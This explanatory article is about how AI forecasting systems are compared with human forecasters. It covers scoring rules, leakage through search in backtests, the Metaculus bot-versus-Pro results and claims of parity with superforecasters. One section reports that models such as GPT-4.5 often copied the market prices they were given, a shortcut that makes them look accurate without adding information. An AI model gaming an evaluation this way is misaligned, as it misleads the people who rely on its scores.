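Suppose an AI scores 0.16 on questions of difficulty 0.20, humans score 0.09 on questions of difficulty 0.10, and the average difficulty is 0.15. The raw gap is +0.07 in the humans' favor, but the adjusted scores are 0.11 for the AI and 0.14 for the humans, which puts the AI ahead by 0.03. This result depends heavily on the difficulty estimates. If the AI's questions really had a difficulty of 0.16, its adjusted score would be 0.15 and the humans would be slightly ahead.

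ForecastBench now converts its adjusted scores into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives superforecasters 70.6 and the best AI systems of early 2026 67.9, equivalent to Brier scores of 0.086 and 0.103. The conversion preserves rankings but can change the projected date at which AI catches up, because a trend that is straight in one measure is curved in the other. The institute says it has no strong evidence on which measure gives the straighter trend.

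### When two scores pick different winners

The choice between the Brier score and the log score can change which forecaster wins. In a hypothetical set of 20 events that all happen, a bot gives 19 of them a 97% chance and the last one 0.1%, while a human gives all of them 75%. The table uses log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss |
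|---|---|---|
| Bot | 0.051 | 0.374 |
| Human | 0.063 | 0.288 |

The bot wins on the Brier score because the penalty for its one terrible forecast is at most 1 point, which its 19 good forecasts outweigh. The human wins on log loss because the bot's penalty for the same forecast is 6.9 points. If the bot's forecast had been 1% instead of 0.1%, its log loss would have been 0.259 and it would have won on both measures. Some testers clip extreme forecasts before scoring them, so the choice of clipping limit can determine the winner. Which score is better depends on the use. Someone who insures against disasters should care a lot about the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

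A smaller reversal occurred in a real experiment. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to optimize different scores and tested them on 965 questions. The copies trained on the Brier score and the log score each beat the other on the score they were trained on (0.1648 against 0.1653 for Brier, −0.5132 against −0.5185 for log). Chance could explain differences this small, but they show how easily the choice of score can change which of two closely matched forecasters ranks higher. Rankings can also depend on the type of question. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated world, some models rank well on yes-or-no questions but lower when forecasting quantities.

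### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster favored the correct side, is easier to understand but much cruder. It treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast, so it gives no incentive to report honest probabilities. Because most questions resolve No, a forecaster can also score well by answering No every time, which would have been 71% accurate on Bosse and colleagues' questions.

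Calibration measures whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. It is useful, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual cases. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in 100 is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners wins instead of one in ten, and none of the others do. But the second forecast is more useful, and it has better (lower) values on both main scores, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 and a log loss of 0.032 against 0.056.

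Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. If a system is ahead on all three, they suggest checking whether it could also make money on a prediction market.

### Mislabeled outcomes

All of these measures depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. In Bosse and colleagues' project, AI agents also decided how the questions had resolved. An expert checked 100 of these decisions and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have canceled. From these four errors, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Human forecasting platforms also have trouble resolving questions. Polymarket has made several mistaken or disputed decisions, and Metaculus has historically canceled about 8% of its questions.

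The log score is especially sensitive to such mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and the platform wrongly records that it happened, the log loss on that question is 6.9. In a test of 100 questions, that one error raises the average log loss by about 0.07 but the average Brier score by only 0.01.

A cautious forecaster can therefore beat an honest one. Paleka and colleagues work through a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction η of the labels is wrong. Someone who reports the true probability every time has an expected log loss of

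1/2 + η.

Someone who knows the same probabilities but never goes below t or above 1 − t does best with t = 2η/(1 + 2η), which gives

1/2 − η + ln(1 + 2η).

With 5% of the labels wrong, the best limits are about 9% and 91%, and the expected loss falls from 0.550 to 0.545. The benefit is small because few of the true probabilities are extreme. It would be larger in a test full of near-certain questions, where part of the measured gap could come from one side being more cautious.

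### Betting on a shared event

A single event can affect the answers to many questions. In September 2024, for example, many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would have estimated the probability of each outcome under each winner and averaged the two, while a gambler would have picked a winner and answered every question as if that result were certain.

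Paleka and colleagues model this with a hidden coin flip. If the hidden coin lands one way, every later flip has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it lands the other way, a 1/3 chance. The honest forecast for each later flip is 1/2, because nobody can see the hidden coin. One gambler always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. These are their expected log scores per flip, where values nearer zero are better:

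| Forecaster | If heads are likelier | If tails are likelier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always says 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Honest, says 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score across the two worlds, but a test takes place in only one of them, and in each world one of the gamblers is expected to win. Adding more flips makes that gambler even more likely to win, because all the flips depend on the same hidden coin.

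Some people gamble like this on purpose. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. Whether language models do anything similar is unclear, and Paleka and colleagues note that the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. But accidental bets can have the same effect when a tester compares many bots and reports the best. Bots with different biases make different bets, and the top bot's biases probably happened to fit the period.

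Luck has the same effect. Suppose 20 bots all have a true Brier score of 0.16, and chance shifts each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. On average, the best bot will score about 0.14. Comparing that bot with a single human crowd chosen in advance makes the AI side look about 0.02 better than it is.

Paleka and colleagues propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own as-of date. Varying only the resolution dates isn't enough, because forecasts made in September 2024 about January 2025 and June 2025 depend on the same election. A gambler with an even chance of guessing right in one period has only a one-in-eight chance of guessing right in all three of three periods. But a new model's training cutoff may be so recent that a backtest has room for only one such period.

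## What live tests fix and what they leave open

### The same searches before and after the outcome

*ForecastGym* compares the evidence in a backtest with what a live forecaster would have seen. In September 2026 the study selected 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all closing within two weeks. Every two days it stored what four commercial search services returned for each question. After the questions had settled, it repeated searches from the last collection date for 60 of them, using the services' own date filters to exclude anything newer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, then forecast from the stored results and from the repeated ones. The table omits the fourth service because it has no such filter.

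| Search results | Questions whose outcome they all but stated | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored live (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Repeated with date filter (Serper) | 43% | 0.194 |
| Repeated with date filter (Tavily) | 60% | 0.137 |
| Repeated with date filter (Exa) | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% in the first row comes from outcomes that were already public on the day, such as a review score that had passed the threshold, and from mistakes by the language model that graded the results. Chance could explain the improvement with Serper but not the other two. The last row differs in search service as well as date, but the change of service explains little of the drop, since Gemini scored about the same with live results from Exa as with live results from Tavily.

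On live evidence, every model trailed the market. Across the 144 settled questions, the market price just before the event scored 0.176, and the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244. Gemini scored 0.218, which was 0.042 worse than the market. With the leaky results from Tavily or Exa, it would have appeared well ahead. The exact size of that false lead is unknown because the leaky scores come from the 60 questions and the market's score comes from all 144. But Gemini's live scores on the two sets were nearly the same, so the smaller set was probably not much easier.

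The effect is larger than the rough estimate of 0.055 from El Lahib and colleagues' results, perhaps because of the topics. Nearly three-quarters of the 150 questions were about sports and culture, and most of the pages that leaked answers were final scores, company earnings and lists of software changes, which appear online as soon as the event is over. Pages about a civil war may reveal an answer less clearly. The models' deficit is also weak evidence about the best AI forecasters, because the test left out the strongest models and the specialized systems that lead public leaderboards.

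### Replaying stored evidence

Stored search results allow a test that falls between a backtest and a live evaluation. A tester records the results while a question is open and gives them to any number of models after it resolves. The record cannot contain later information, whatever dates the pages carry, and it preserves the search engine's ranking at the time. Every model reads the same pages, so the tester can also separate search quality from reasoning quality. In *ForecastGym*, changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while changing the model moved the score by at most 0.027.

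Replaying stored search results prevents leakage through search but not through training, so *ForecastGym* ranks only models released before a batch of questions opened. As in any other backtest, newer models need newer questions, and someone must store search results for those questions while they are open.

The agents also can't run searches of their own. Gemini, which this time knew the outcomes, reviewed the forecasts that trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the pages the models were shown as to misreading. Often another search service had returned the missing fact, or the model that wrote the queries had not searched for it. In one case, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album. The market gave a 99% chance that sales would exceed 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.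 The traders presumably had access to sales data that the searches missed. A replay can't show whether a better agent would have looked for that data.

### Metaculus's bots and Pros

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared bots with its own selected experts, the Pro Forecasters, in a tournament now called FutureEval. It uses questions that nobody can answer yet, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Ten Pros answered a random third of those questions, with three days for each, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half before each question closed.

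Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer. This avoids comparing the luckiest of many bots with a human team chosen in advance, because luck on one set of questions does not carry over to the other. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability),

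where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots say 60% and the Pros 75%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47. A negative average means that the Pros were more accurate, which is the opposite sign from the forecasting gap.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
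| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figure and a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. In Q2 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026, the difference was 0.3%.

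A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that the teams are equal. The Q4 2024 result was not significant either, yet the Pros won clearly in the next two seasons. To support a claim of equality, a tester has to decide how large a difference would be negligible and show that all plausible differences fall within that range. If 5 points either way counted as negligible, the spring result would just qualify and the summer result would not.

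The evidence that the bots improved is much stronger than the evidence that they tied the Pros, since the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 don't come close to overlapping. The interval also shrank by more than half on a similar number of questions, which means the two teams' forecasts had become more alike on individual questions. The bots may have learned to reason as the Pros do, or both teams may have relied on the same public sources. Those sources could include prediction market prices on similar questions, which remain visible even when the Pros' forecasts are hidden.

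The Pros still won 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Individual results also favored the Pros more than the team results did. Nine Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

A bot's apparent skill also depends on which people it competes against. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. That put it in the top 3%, but only 54 entrants had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked in the bottom half of that group.

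### Parity with the superforecasters of 2024

The best-known claim of equality comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines several models' forecasts. The institute could not rule out that the superforecasters were equal in accuracy to Cassi's system (one-sided p = 0.41) or to systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (one-sided p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which no AI had done before.

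The AI systems and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the institute compares them with later AI forecasts by adjusting for difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) shows that the benchmark uses the market's own Brier score as the difficulty of market questions, so the adjusted score measures how far a forecaster beats the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their questions, where the market scored 0.1003, giving them an edge of 0.0173. Cassi's edge on its own questions was 0.0220.

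This comparison assumes that the markets were equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. If traders now use AI, prices may be more accurate than in 2024, and an edge of the same size may be harder to achieve. The human result is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge that runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. It rests on only 57 market questions, which count for as much in the overall score as 521 questions generated from databases.

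When it published the claim, the institute cautioned that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that they are more consistent with AI matching human forecasters than with AI leading them.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, thinks these caveats are too easy to miss. It objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline still dates from July 2024. It also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although their method depends on discussion and updating, and research has found that teams beat individuals.

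The frozen baseline is a serious weakness, though it is not clear that it favors the AI systems. People forecasting today could use AI tools that did not exist in 2024, which would probably make them better. But nobody has measured how much, and superforecasters working without such tools may not have improved at all. The scoring partly addresses the complaint that the human forecasters worked alone, because the human forecast is the group's median and so benefits from averaging, though not from discussion. FutureEval's Pros do discuss their forecasts, and the bots have nearly caught up with them too. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments as evidence for its side. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reports that most of that lead had disappeared in the spring results.

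The score of a frozen baseline can also change in confusing ways. In April 2026 the superforecasters had a Brier Index, where higher is better, of 80.3 on market questions. By August it was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their edge over the market was the same. Dominus traces the fall to a rise in average question difficulty as new questions resolved. The benchmark adds this average back to everyone's adjusted score, so the rise affects all forecasters and doesn't change their order. But comparing an AI's August score with the superforecasters' April score would give the wrong result.

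The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander still cited the July post as evidence that AI equals or beats the best humans (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

### Copying the crowd

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that the leading systems may be copying market prices, citing a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given. The figure is correct. The Forecasting Research Institute itself reported it in 2025 and called copying a shortcut. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of it.

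Comparing an AI with a crowd is circular if the AI copies the crowd's forecasts. If the AI submits the crowd's number, it will have the same error as the crowd on every question, however little it knows about the subject. A live test does not prevent this, because copying requires no information from the future. The result would also not help a government or company with a question that no crowd has forecast.

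*ForecastGym* hid market prices from the models in its main test and showed them to Gemini in a separate one. When Gemini saw the prices, its disagreement with the market fell by about half and its Brier score improved by 0.018, leaving it 0.010 behind the market. Without the hidden-price test, readers could easily have concluded that Gemini had nearly caught up with the market through its own reasoning.

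Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring the AI's edge over the crowd, meaning the crowd's error minus the AI's. An AI that copies the crowd has an edge of zero. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are fair because other people had singled out these two beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had ranked first on much of the same data.

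Good Judgment's suspicion about copying also applies to the superforecasters, who saw the market price on all 90 of their market questions and sometimes mentioned it in their explanations. Copying that price alone could not produce Cassi's edge of 0.0220, because even a perfect copy of the price on the due date has an edge of zero. A system could still beat a small market by copying a larger one with a similar question, and we can't tell from Cassi's forecasts alone whether it did so.

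*Beyond Brier* points out that using the edge doesn't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions, because it subtracts the same crowd error from every forecaster's score. A forecaster that copies the market price and adjusts it slightly may still rank above one that reasons independently and does nearly as well.

A better way to test whether the AI adds information is to mix its forecast with the crowd's and see whether the mixture is more accurate than the crowd alone. Halawi and colleagues found such an improvement in 2024, but in a backtest, where leaked information could have the same effect. In *ForecastGym*, a mixture with 20% of the weight on the models scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176, so those models apparently added no information.

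### Long horizons and large samples

Live tests need many questions to distinguish forecasters who are nearly equal. In spring 2026, FutureEval's head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points, a test would need about 1,650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

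ForecastBench gets larger samples by generating questions from database templates, but these questions test a narrower skill. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, shrink the sample because a tester can score only those whose condition comes true. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test.

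Testing a long-range forecast live means waiting for the outcome. *ForecastGym*'s questions closed within 14 days, and the questions in FutureEval's spring season resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes longer-range questions, but it ranks new systems after only 50 days, when most of those questions are still open. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026.
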